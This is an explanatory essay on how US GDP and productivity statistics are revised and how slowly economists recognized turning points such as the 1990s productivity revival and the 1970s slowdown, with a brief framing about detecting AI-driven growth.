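# How Late Official Statistics Recognize Economic Turning Points, and What That Means for AI

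## How official economic statistics are made and revised

Official economic statistics are the figures on output, jobs, prices and income that government agencies publish at regular intervals. In the United States, two agencies produce most of those economists use to judge the state of the economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), in the Commerce Department, estimates gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services the country produces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in the Labor Department, counts jobs and hours worked and calculates labor productivity, or output per hour. The Federal Reserve uses the productivity figures to assess the economy when it sets monetary policy, and the Congressional Budget Office uses them in its budget projections.

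A turning point is the month or quarter in which the economy moves from growth to recession or back, or in which its trend growth shifts. Trend growth is the underlying rate without temporary swings. Economists can't observe it, so they estimate it from figures that are published after the event and then revised, sometimes for years. They have often recognized recessions, booms and shifts in long-run growth well after these began. If artificial intelligence were to speed up growth, economists would have to detect this in the same figures.

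### One quarter, from first estimate to settled figure

The third quarter of 2026 ended on September 30. About a month later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its first figure, the advance estimate, which showed real (inflation-adjusted) GDP growing at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so an error in one quarter's growth looks about four times as large in the published rate. On November 25, BEA raised the figure to 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). The next day, President Donald Trump called for an investigation and alleged that the change was deliberate, according to EconoTimes (2026). BEA attributed the change to updated estimates of investment and consumer spending.

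Changes of this kind happen because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has to make its advance estimate before several important series for the last month of the quarter are available, so it fills the gaps with assumptions. BEA's *Technical Note* (2009) compares the assumed values for December 2008 with the actual ones. BEA had assumed goods exports at an annual rate of $1,142 billion, but the Census Bureau then counted $1,065 billion. It had also assumed that makers of nondurable goods were running down their inventories at a rate of $70 billion, but the data showed $115 billion. These and other corrections changed the estimate for the quarter from a 3.8 percent decline to a 6.2 percent decline in four weeks.

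By that standard, the November 2026 revision was modest. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, by the BEA economists Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), gives a range for revisions from the advance to the second estimate, based on data from 1999 to 2022. If later revisions resemble earlier ones, nine in ten should lie between −0.87 and +1.07 percentage points. The November rise of 0.9 points is within that range, but near the top.

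BEA's third estimate, due on December 23, is the last of the first round. The agency revises the quarter again in its annual update, which now comes out in September and can revise data from as far back as five years. By then, slower records have arrived. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2012) explained in a briefing that data on some kinds of state and local spending, and tax data on corporate profits and proprietors' income, arrive two years late.

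About every five years, a comprehensive update also changes definitions, classifications and methods. Economists call a periodic correction based on fuller records or new definitions a benchmark revision. In 2013, for example, BEA began counting spending on research and development, and on artistic originals, as investment and therefore as output. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* that the 2013 update raised measured GDP for 2011 by 3.1 percent. It raised average annual growth from 1995 to 2011 by only about 0.17 percentage points, because the figures for earlier years went up too.

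Each of these rounds produces a vintage, the data series as it stood on a given date. Real-time data are the vintages people had when they made a judgment, and they can differ a good deal from the data available today. Fixler and colleagues found that the advance estimate of real GDP growth differed from the latest available figure by an average of 1.21 percentage points, ignoring the direction of the change. The third estimate, which draws on two more months of data, was hardly any closer, with an average difference of 1.19 points. Most of the revision comes with the annual and comprehensive updates.

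BEA describes its GDP estimates in terms of reliability rather than accuracy, because nobody can know the true value of GDP. Reliability means how close repeated estimates are to each other and whether they give the same general picture. Fixler and colleagues judge the early estimates reliable, partly because the advance and latest figures for nominal GDP growth (growth not adjusted for inflation) had the same sign 97 percent of the time. This test is lenient because nominal GDP seldom shrinks, and its growth averaged 4.6 percent over the period. Detecting a change in growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent requires much more precision.

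### From GDP to productivity

BLS calculates its main productivity figure by dividing an index of nonfarm business output, based on BEA data, by an index of hours worked. The nonfarm business sector produces about three-quarters of GDP. It leaves out government, private households and most nonprofit organizations because BEA infers their output mainly from inputs such as wages. Under that method, an hour of a civil servant's work counts as the same amount of output this year as last, regardless of how much the civil servant gets done. The data on hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers, which BLS checks once a year against near-complete payroll records.

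For small changes, the division amounts to a subtraction:

productivity growth ≈ output growth − hours growth

The first estimate of productivity growth appears within 40 days of the end of the quarter, roughly a week after the advance GDP estimate, and BLS revises it as BEA revises GDP. For the third quarter of 2026, the first estimate was 3.6 percent. On December 8, BLS raised it to 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020, because output growth had been revised up by 1.2 points and hours growth down by 0.1 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2026, *Productivity and Costs*). The new figure is still provisional. Glaser and colleagues found that revisions to productivity growth become negligible only after about five years, which for this quarter means late 2031.

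Economists also use a broader measure, total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. Measuring TFP also requires an estimate of the whole capital stock, which makes it less certain than labor productivity and harder to measure promptly (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005, *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*).

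### Four sources of delay

Several different things can hold up the discovery of a turning point, and they call for different remedies.

Publication lag is the time between a period and the first official number for it, such as the roughly 40 days before BLS publishes a productivity figure.

Revision lag is the time between the first number and one close to the settled value. BLS reported productivity growth of 2.8 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025, then cut the figure to 1.8 percent (RTTNews, *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much Less Than Previously Estimated In Q4*). By June it was 1.6 percent (Quartz, 2026).

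Definition lag is the time it takes statisticians to change a classification or price index that hides a development. For example, estimated average productivity growth for 1989 to 1995 was revised from 0.89 percent in the September 1996 data to 1.40 percent in the February 2000 data, after BEA had begun to count software as investment (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED Blog, 2026).

Recognition lag is the time analysts need to tell a lasting change from noise, even with correct data. *Lessons From the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2010) cites a 2007 study in which Benati left out revisions and still found that important changes in productivity trends become apparent only after several years.

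An analyst who needs several years of data to identify a new trend will always have to use some recent years that BEA has not finished revising. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) conclude that revisions made several years after the first figures have added to the uncertainty about current US productivity trends.

### Why productivity changes more than its ingredients

Suppose BEA first estimates output growth at 3.0 percent and BLS estimates hours growth at 2.0 percent, so productivity growth is 1.0 percent. The agencies then use later data to revise output growth to 3.5 percent and hours growth to 1.8 percent. Output growth has risen by only a sixth and hours growth has fallen by only a tenth, but productivity growth has risen by 70 percent, to 1.7 percent. If both growth rates had been revised up by half a point, productivity growth would not have changed.

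Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, give two reasons why subtracting labor growth from output growth produces unreliable early estimates. First, firms that produce more usually employ more labor, so output and labor rise and fall together, and the difference between them varies less than output does. An error of a given size is therefore larger relative to that variation. Second, output and labor data come largely from different sources, so their errors move together less than output and labor do, and a correction to one brings no matching correction to the other.

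Their 2010 paper puts this into a formula. The noise-to-signal ratio, φ, compares the typical revision to productivity growth with the normal variation in productivity growth. Its square is

φ² = (a² + b² − 2gab) / (A² + B² − 2rAB)

where a and b are the typical sizes of revisions to output growth and labor growth, and g is the correlation between those revisions. A and B are the standard deviations of the two growth rates themselves, and r is the correlation between them. A high r makes the bottom of the fraction small. Only a high g would shrink the top to match, and g is low.

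Jacobs and van Norden measured productivity as GDP per employed person. For annual growth, they found a φ² of 0.19 for output, 0.09 for employment and 0.94 for productivity, so the revisions to productivity growth were nearly as large as its ups and downs. Most of the 0.94 came from revisions to output. Output growth had 3.4 times the variance of productivity growth, so output's 0.19 becomes 0.65 when its revisions are compared with the variation in productivity growth. Glaser and colleagues used hours worked instead of employment, for nonfarm business from 2000 to 2015, and found a still substantial φ² of 0.56 for productivity. The correlation between revisions to output and revisions to hours was only 0.17.

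In 2005, Anderson and Kliesen published two sets of figures on the size of revisions in percentage points. The first shows how much each annual revision changed growth over the latest nine quarters. The second compares the first published growth rate for a single quarter with the most recent one. The 2024 BLS study adds quarters from after 2000.

| Average revision to nonfarm business growth, ignoring sign (percentage points, annual rate) | Output | Hours | Productivity |
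|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-quarter growth, at each annual revision, 1994–2005 (Anderson and Kliesen) | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Single-quarter growth, first against latest figure, 1985–2005 (Anderson and Kliesen) | 1.58 | 1.06 | 1.84 |
| Single-quarter growth, first figure against the figure five or more years later, 2000–2010 (Glaser and colleagues) | about 1.7 | about 0.9 | about 1.7 |

The last two rows measure slightly different things, but they show no sign of much improvement. In percentage points, productivity revisions are about equal to output revisions or only slightly larger. But productivity grows much more slowly than output. From 1973 to 1994, nonfarm business output grew by 3.2 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, so a typical revision to one quarter's productivity growth was larger than the average productivity growth rate.

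Averaging growth over longer periods only partly solves the problem of revisions. Jacobs and van Norden found that the middle 80 percent of revisions to five-year growth in nonfarm productivity ranged from −1.0 to +3.9 percentage points in total, or roughly −0.2 to +0.8 points a year. Many of these revisions came more than five years after the first figures. Revisions of this size could create or erase an apparent shift of half a point a year in the trend.

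Glaser and colleagues found no relationship between early and later revisions, so an analyst cannot use the early ones to predict the later ones. Early revisions replace projections with data, while later ones mostly change sources, methods and concepts. In their sample, average productivity growth for 2000 to 2015 was 2.18 percent in the first estimates, 2.31 percent after the second revision and 1.86 percent five years later.

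### Few early revisions do not mean good data

In his 1994 presidential address to the American Economic Association, which Anderson and Kliesen summarize, the economist Zvi Griliches argued against trusting figures just because they are rarely revised. He divided the economy into well-measured sectors, such as manufacturing, and poorly measured ones, such as most services. Good data on manufacturing arrive quickly, and statisticians use them to correct the first estimates within months. They have less data on services, so they extrapolate from past data and interpolate between the available data points. The estimates for services then stay unchanged for a long time because no new data arrive to correct them.

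Anderson and Kliesen see support for this in the size of revisions to quarterly productivity growth, which averaged 2.20 percentage points in manufacturing and 1.84 in nonfarm business as a whole. But productivity growth also swings more in manufacturing, which weakens the comparison. Jacobs and van Norden measured revisions to annual growth relative to the normal variation of each series and found that the first year's revisions were smaller in manufacturing (a ratio of 0.34) than in nonfarm business (0.43), though their manufacturing vintages begin only in 1997. Griliches's argument depends more on when good data arrive than on the average size of revisions.

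Jacobs and van Norden report that Italy's labor productivity figures are revised much less than American ones, and they suggest that one reason may be that more of the errors in the Italian data stay uncorrected. In the United States, the most consequential revision was to productivity in the service sectors. The first data for the 1990s showed no acceleration, but the figures published by 2005 showed trend growth more than doubling around 1995.

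## The US productivity revival of the 1990s

In data that BLS had published by 2005, output per hour in US nonfarm business grew by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, twice as fast as from 1973 to 1994. Economists now date the acceleration to around 1995. Some had expected productivity to speed up for years, because businesses had bought computers in large numbers since the 1970s with little visible effect on productivity growth. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as Solow's paradox.

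Productivity growth had picked up by 1996, but the published figures did not show this clearly until mid-1998. Most forecasters left their long-run projections almost unchanged until early 2000.

### What the data showed at each date

At the start of 1995, the figures looked promising, showing productivity growth of 2.7 percent in 1992, 1.5 percent in 1993 and 2.2 percent in 1994. These numbers come from *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004), which collected vintages from successive issues of the annual Economic Report of the President. Figures published during the first three quarters of 1995 also pointed to faster growth.

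A year later, revisions had removed most of this growth. In the January 1996 vintage, growth was 0.2 percent for 1993 and 0.5 percent for 1994. One reason was that BEA had stopped valuing every year's output at 1987 prices, which gave computers too much weight in later years because they had become much cheaper since 1987. It switched to chain weights, which update the prices every year, and this lowered measured growth in recent years.

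By mid-1996 the figure for 1995 had also dropped below 1 percent, and by January 1997 it was 0.2 percent. In the data available in early 2004, it was still only 0.6 percent, and the first strong year was 1996. So the hint of an acceleration in the early 1995 data was a false signal, even though a real acceleration followed soon afterward.

| Data as of | Growth in 1994 (percent) | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
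|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 1996 | 0.5 | 1.1 | | | | |
| Jan. 1997 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | | | |
| Jan. 1998 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | | |
| Jan. 1999 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | |
| Jan. 2000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Jan. 2001 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Jan. 2004 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The table draws on Edge and colleagues. Each row gives productivity growth in nonfarm business according to the figures available in that month. The first figure for each year uses three quarters of data because BLS had not yet published the fourth.

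In the January 1997 row, productivity growth appears to be slowing. Anderson and Kliesen date the first sign of an acceleration in the published data to the third quarter of 1997, and clear support for it to mid-1998. That summer, revisions raised estimated productivity growth over the latest nine quarters from 1.55 to 2.06 percent a year, the largest upward revision they record for the 1990s. The estimate of 1996 growth nearly doubled between January 1998 and January 1999.

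Edge and colleagues see no evidence of an acceleration in the vintages up to early 1998. The two accounts differ because, in the January 1998 figures, growth of 1.3 percent in 1996 and 1.9 percent in 1997 was strong next to the three years before but only about half a point above the average since the early 1970s. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that two such years were weak evidence of an acceleration.

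### How slowly the forecasts moved

Three regular forecasts show what informed observers believed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers publish theirs each winter. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, in its Survey of Professional Forecasters, asks mostly private economists every February for their view of the next ten years.

| Long-run productivity growth forecast early in (percent a year) | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters (mean) |
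|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The levels are not strictly comparable, because the Council looked six to nine years ahead, CBO looked about eleven years ahead, and the survey did not specify its measure of productivity. (The figures are from Edge and colleagues; Anderson and Kliesen put CBO's 1997 forecast at 1.1 percent.) But the three series moved together. CBO and the survey lowered their forecasts slightly between 1995 and 1997, while actual growth was rising. CBO was the first to raise its forecast noticeably. The Council's forecast was still 1.3 percent in early 1999, about half a year after the data had begun to clearly support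 an acceleration. Over the following year, CBO raised its forecast by half a point and the other two rose by 0.7 points each.

The Council's projections were low because they stayed close to the past average. Its 1996 report projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year from late 1995 to the end of 2002, near its estimate of 1.4 percent a year for 1973 to 1995. According to data from early 2004, growth averaged 2.7 percent a year from 1996 to 2002.

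Individual economists revised their estimates in the same way. In the fall of 1997 Alan Blinder of Princeton, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, put trend productivity growth at 1.1 percent, the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, a prominent skeptic about computers, estimated 1.85 percent in 1999. He raised this to 2.25 percent in 2000, partly because of new methods in the national accounts, and to 2.5 percent in 2003. He had earlier argued that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90 percent of the economy.

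The forecasters' slowness to revise their estimates can largely be explained by the data they had. Edge and colleagues closely reproduced the path of those estimates by applying a simple statistical rule, the Kalman filter, to the data available at the time. By 2000 some forecasters had arguably raised their estimates too far. In January 1997 the business economists in the Blue Chip survey forecast long-run economic growth that implied productivity growth of about 1.4 percent. By September 2000 their forecasts implied about 2.7 percent, which Anderson and Kliesen, writing in 2005, judged too optimistic.

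### Services, price indexes and software

Official figures missed some of the growth because of how statisticians measure services. To estimate how much a law firm or hospital produced, they divide its earnings, which they know roughly, by a price index. If earnings rise by 5 percent and the index by 4 percent, measured output rises by about 1 percent. But if the price of the same quality of service rose by only 2 percent, output grew by about 3 percent, and the official figures for output and productivity both miss about 2 points of growth. According to Anderson and Kliesen, BEA used components of the consumer price index to calculate about 57 percent of business output, so any error in those components carried over into measured productivity.

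In 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked two staff economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the productivity figures by type of business. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010, *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*). Few people thought this plausible, and errors in the price indexes were the suspected cause. But Corrado and Slifman also concluded that the data did not support the view that productivity growth had accelerated.

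Their finding did not by itself show that the official figures had missed an acceleration. If BLS understates growth by half a point every year, measured growth still speeds up when true growth does. To hide the acceleration, the error would have had to grow in the mid-1990s. The Fed's staff raised this problem in a report to Congress in February 1997. They wrote that research suggested the official figures understated productivity growth, but that it was "less clear" whether the understatement had been increasing.

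A study of large companies from 1987 to 1996 found that service firms owned almost twice as much information technology per employee as manufacturers did. If much of the gain from computers came in services, the official figures would have missed more of that gain as it grew. Later revisions raised services growth a good deal. Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth, for example, described stagnant services productivity in 2001 but were reporting a revival by 2003.

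Software was a separate problem. Until October 1999, BEA counted business purchases of software as an intermediate expense, like electricity or paper. If a bank paid $100,000 for a program, BEA added that amount to the software company's output but subtracted it from the bank's, so GDP did not change. Under the new rules, the same purchase counted as investment and added $100,000 to GDP. The change raised measured growth whenever software spending grew faster than the rest of the economy, including in the years before 1995.

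The 1999 revision did less to reveal the acceleration than people often suppose. *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that average growth for 1989 to 1995 was 0.89 percent in the 1996 data, 1.40 percent in the February 2000 data and 1.51 percent in the June 2026 data. The post presents the 1999 revision as bringing the data closer to the acceleration that Greenspan believed in, but nearly all of those years came before growth picked up, so raising their growth estimates makes the later years stand out less.

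The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the changes in method added 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth from 1987 to 1994, but only 0.2 points from 1995 to 1998. The data vintages that Edge and colleagues collected show a similar pattern for productivity. Between January 1999 and January 2000, estimates of average productivity growth rose from 0.9 to 1.55 percent for 1990 to 1995, and from 2.0 to 2.5 percent for 1996 to 1998. The acceleration between the two periods was already visible in the January 1999 data, at about 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 a year later.

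Estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) show the same pattern. Before the revision, William Gullickson and Michael Harper had estimated that industries outside manufacturing contributed nothing to TFP growth in private business. With the new data, they estimated a contribution of 0.5 percentage points a year for 1990 to 1995 and 0.6 points for 1995 to 1999. The revision thus raised estimated growth in both periods but hardly altered the estimated change in growth around 1995.

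The revision still mattered to forecasters, because they had to predict the level of growth, but it does not explain most of the jump in their forecasts. In the fall of 1999, respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters said the revision had changed their estimates of long-run growth by an average of about 0.2 points. The survey's productivity forecast rose by 0.7 points that winter. Much of the rest probably came from another strong year and upward revisions to the most recent years.

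### What resolved Solow's paradox

The best-known explanation of the revival comes from Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, who looked back on it in 2002 and 2003. They used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour into three parts:

productivity growth = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share × growth in labor quality) + TFP growth

Economists call the first part capital deepening. Labor quality rises when, for example, workers become better educated. TFP growth is whatever remains.

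Productivity grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster from 1995 to 2000 than from 1973 to 1995. As Anderson and Kliesen summarize the results, capital deepening accounted for about 0.5 points of this increase. Faster TFP growth in the industries that made information technology added about a quarter of a point, and faster TFP growth in all other industries added about an eighth. In this account, the revival began when the makers of chips, computers and telecommunications equipment became more efficient and cut their prices. Other businesses then bought much more of the equipment. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve reached similar results and also traced the revival to falling semiconductor prices.

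These results depend on uncertain price indexes. Oliner and Sichel measured TFP growth in chipmaking by how fast chip prices fell, so a faster fall in the index counts as faster productivity growth. The producer price index for chips began to fall much faster in early 1997, but Michael Holdway of BLS thought this was probably because BLS had begun to use prices from catalogs and trade publications as well as manufacturers' list prices. Anderson and Kliesen ask whether the studies would have reached the same conclusion if chip prices had fallen as fast from 1993 to 1997 as they did afterward. The role of information technology in the revival seems well established, but its timing and exact share are less certain.

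Solow's paradox may also be less puzzling than it seemed, because computers may have added little to output in the 1980s, roughly as the official figures showed. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, using surveys of several hundred large firms from 1987 to 1991, estimated that a dollar of computer capital added about 81 cents a year to output, or around 50 cents after depreciation. That is a very high return, but in another sample of large firms, information technology made up only about 2 percent of tangible assets in 1987 and 8 percent in 1996. Even a high return on such a small share adds little to a firm's total output. In later work, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the returns were small in the first year and grew over time, and other studies found the largest gains at firms that reorganized their work.

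### How Greenspan read the economy

Greenspan became the best-known exception to the general caution. His reasoning is on record because the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Fed's interest rates, publishes transcripts of its meetings after five years.

In December 1992 he told the committee that the recovery from the recent recession was coming mostly from productivity. He saw two possible reasons. Firms might be using existing workers and machines more fully, as they do after any recession, or the productivity trend might have shifted because better software was at last making computers useful. His evidence for the second included a breakfast with manufacturing executives and Microsoft's stock market value. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) treats this meeting as the real start of the committee's learning about the acceleration.

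Greenspan drew much of his evidence from outside the productivity statistics. In a 2004 speech he recalled that orders for high-tech equipment had picked up in 1993, which seemed odd in a sluggish economy. Plant managers apparently expected high returns from the new equipment, and orders and profits kept rising in 1994 and 1995. Hourly pay and profit margins were increasing, yet prices were rising slowly.

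From this last fact he inferred that productivity must be growing faster than the statistics showed. If labor is the main cost of production, then approximately

price growth = growth in hourly pay − productivity growth + growth in profit margins

and therefore

productivity growth = growth in hourly pay + growth in profit margins − price growth

If pay rises by 4 percent, margins do not shrink and prices rise by only 1 percent, productivity must be growing by about 3 percent. At a Federal Reserve meeting in May 1997, Greenspan used data on hourly compensation to argue that productivity had grown by about 3 percent over the past year. The staff's estimate of the trend was 1.2 percent.

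He applied this reasoning mainly to nonfinancial corporations. This group excludes banks, whose output is hard to define, and the unincorporated businesses whose figures he distrusted. Anderson and Kliesen's 2005 paper partly supports this choice. The first figures for four-quarter productivity growth in this sector accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the final figures, compared with 38 percent for nonfarm business as a whole. But the average revision was slightly larger for nonfinancial corporations, at 1.15 points compared with 1.02.

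The corporate figures also cast doubt on the rest of the data. Strong productivity growth in corporations and a weak overall average implied that productivity in unincorporated businesses was falling. By March 1999 Greenspan put the fall at about 2 percent a year since the late 1970s, which he called "just not credible."

Slow price growth can have many causes, and his method could not tell them apart. The Fed's staff pointed to cheap imports. Greenspan himself had argued in 1995 that fear of losing their jobs was keeping workers from demanding higher pay, and he did not drop this explanation until February 1999. The staff also remembered a false alarm. In August 1992, David Stockton, one of the Fed's senior economists, reminded the committee that after the recession of the early 1980s many people had wrongly thought trend productivity growth had risen to 2 percent or more.

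Later data do not fully support Greenspan's first claims either. In March 1993 he told the committee that productivity was picking up and that this was probably real. That September he predicted that better data would make the first half of the year look stronger. Data published in early 2004 show productivity growing by only 0.5 percent in 1993, 1.3 percent in 1994 and 0.6 percent in 1995. The acceleration he described did not begin until around 1996. In December 1995 he was more careful. He told the committee that "the data are lousy," but he presented the technological change as a hypothesis and said it would take five to ten years to be sure of it.

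Greenspan's timing was much better in 1996 and 1997. In February 1997 the staff lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.1 to 0.9 percent. At the same meeting, Greenspan said the one thing he and his colleagues knew about the official productivity data was "that they are wrong." In March he added that productivity "may actually be accelerating." The estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was 0.7 percent in January 1997, but had been revised to 2.5 percent two years later.

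### What the Fed did with interest rates

According to a popular story, Greenspan spotted the productivity boom, understood that it would hold down inflation, and persuaded the Fed not to raise interest rates. This is close to what happened from 1996 to 1998. The Fed cut its target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, to 5.25 percent in January 1996, raised it to 5.5 percent in March 1997, and then left it unchanged until the fall of 1998. Unemployment fell to an average of 4.9 percent in 1997 and 4.5 percent in 1998, levels at which most economists of the time would have expected inflation to rise.

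Productivity did play a part in these decisions. Greenspan later said that the Corrado and Slifman study was the key research he used against colleagues who wanted to raise the rate at once. In March 1998 the staff told the committee that it had not raised rates the previous fall because it was uncertain about supply, including whether faster productivity growth could sustain a faster expansion. Members could no longer rule out that productivity had accelerated, and that was enough for the committee to hold off, even without being convinced.

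The economist Dean Baker disputes journalists' usual account. He argues that if the statistics understated productivity growth, they understated output growth by the same amount. Suppose the economy was really growing by 4 percent instead of 3, and could sustain 3.5 percent instead of 2.5. Either way, it was growing half a point faster than it could sustain. On this view, Greenspan agreed with everyone else about how close the economy was to its limits and disagreed only about measurement. Baker says the real dispute was over how far unemployment could fall before inflation rose. Many economists then believed inflation would rise if unemployment fell below about 6 percent.

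Baker is right about the arithmetic, and much of what Greenspan said in the committee was about measurement. But Greenspan also claimed that productivity growth was increasing, which matters for unemployment because wages respond slowly to a change in productivity growth. When productivity growth speeds up, labor costs per unit of output grow more slowly for a while, and unemployment can fall further without raising inflation. Greenspan made this connection in 2004, when he said the structural changes had cast doubt on the idea of a high and stable limit for unemployment.

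The popular story does not hold for the years that followed. Furman (2026), who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Barack Obama, calls it "largely wrong" in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, a Financial Times article. He was responding to people, including the Fed nominee Kevin Warsh, who cited the story to argue for lower rates. Furman accepts that Greenspan saw the productivity acceleration earlier than most. But in June 1999, a month after a speech in which Greenspan credited productivity for lower inflation, the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, rose by about half a point over the following year.

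The Fed raised its target interest rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75 to 6.5 percent. Furman calls this aggressive tightening, but the first three increases only reversed cuts the Fed had made in the fall of 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The next three took the rate a full point above its level for most of 1997 and 1998.

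By then the staff no longer doubted the acceleration. They raised their estimate of trend growth to 1.9 percent in March 1999, 2.25 percent by May 1999 and 3 percent in February 2000. But these higher estimates became an argument for raising rates. Faster productivity growth raised expected profits, which lifted share prices, consumer spending and business investment. Demand therefore rose at once, while the economy's capacity grew only gradually. Laurence Meyer, a member of the Fed's board, cited a staff forecast in which an extra 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth added half a point to demand growth. Staff simulations in 1998 had already suggested that any benefit for inflation would be temporary.

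Greenspan accepted much of this argument. In February 2000 he said that productivity was still holding inflation down, but that the gap between demand and supply had to close. In May he told the committee that he saw no sign of a real deterioration in inflation, and then recommended raising the rate by half a point. The Fed seems to have been patient while the acceleration in productivity was uncertain, and to have raised rates once nearly everyone there believed in it.

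### The revision of 2001

The staff raised its estimate of the trend again in August 2000, to 3.5 percent, after revised data showed productivity growing by 5 to 6 percent. In early 2001 CBO and the Council of Economic Advisers published their highest forecasts of the period.

In the summer of 2001, BEA's annual revision lowered its figures for recent output. Anderson and Kliesen's figures show productivity growth over the latest nine quarters falling from 3.05 to 2.28 percent a year, though their text describes this as three-year growth. The 0.77-point cut was the largest revision in either direction in their 1994–2005 series. Nearly all of it came from the revision to output. In August, Fed staff noted that the inflation figures for the period had hardly changed, so productivity could explain less of the low inflation of the late 1990s than they had thought. By December, with the economy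 in recession, they had cut their estimate of trend growth to about 2 percent for 2001 and 1.5 percent for 2002.

The acceleration remained in the revised data. In January 2001, the data showed productivity growing 1.4 percentage points a year faster from 1996 to 2000 than from 1990 to 1995. In the data available a year later, the difference between the same periods was 1.1 points.

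## The productivity slowdowns of 1973 and the mid-2000s

Forecasters have been just as slow to recognize productivity slowdowns as speedups. US productivity growth fell by about half around 1973, but the Council of Economic Advisers did not lower its estimate of the trend by a similar proportion until early 1979. Growth slowed again around 2004, and ten years later economists were still debating when and why. These delays suggest that the ones in the 1990s did not come from a reluctance to believe good news.

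### The Council's estimates in the 1970s

Productivity in nonfarm business grew about 3 percent a year from 1949 to 1972. In early 1970 the Council estimated trend growth for the whole economy at 2.8 percent. It lowered this to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Edge and colleagues compared these estimates with those from the Kalman filter, the rule they also used for the 1990s. Their version moves the estimated trend about a ninth of the way toward each new year's growth rate.

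| Early in | Council's estimate of the trend (percent a year) | Filter, data of the time | Filter, data as of 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1974 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1975 | | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 1976 | | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1977 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1979 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The filter uses data on nonfarm business, so the changes are easier to compare than the levels. Between 1970 and 1980, the Council lowered its estimate by 1.3 points. The filter's estimate fell by 1.2 points with the data available at the time, but by only about 0.6 points with the data available in 2004. Errors in the early data therefore made the slowdown look worse and easier to see, whereas revision lag helped hide the acceleration of the 1990s. The Council still took more than five years to recognize the slowdown's full size, which suggests that recognition lag was the main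 cause of the delay.

The Council made its first cut before the productivity figures had turned bad. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) attributes this to inflation, which had accelerated in 1973 even though the economy seemed to be operating well below capacity. The energy crisis and a deep recession followed. Productivity fell by about 3.5 percent in 1974, the first sizable drop since World War II, and for the next two years economists struggled to tell how much of the weakness would last.

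### Perry's case against a large slowdown

George Perry of the Brookings Institution was among those who thought most of the slowdown was temporary. Perry (1977), in *Potential Output and Productivity*, argued that 1974 was a freak year because businesses misjudged the recession and kept hiring long after output began to fall, so output per hour dropped much more than it normally would. He therefore left 1974 out of his estimates and asked whether productivity in 1975 and 1976 was unusually low for an economy with high unemployment.

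Perry's equation assumed a constant productivity growth trend of about 2.7 percent a year from 1954 to 1976. It gave less weight to the hours of lower-paid groups, because many new workers were young people and women in low-paid jobs. In 1976, productivity was 0.6 percent below the prediction from one version of the equation and 1.1 percent below the prediction from another. The equation had made comparable errors in seven of the twenty years before 1974. Perry concluded that the period was "unusual, but not unusually unusual." He added that the earlier errors had disappeared in later years, but that nobody yet knew whether the new ones would.

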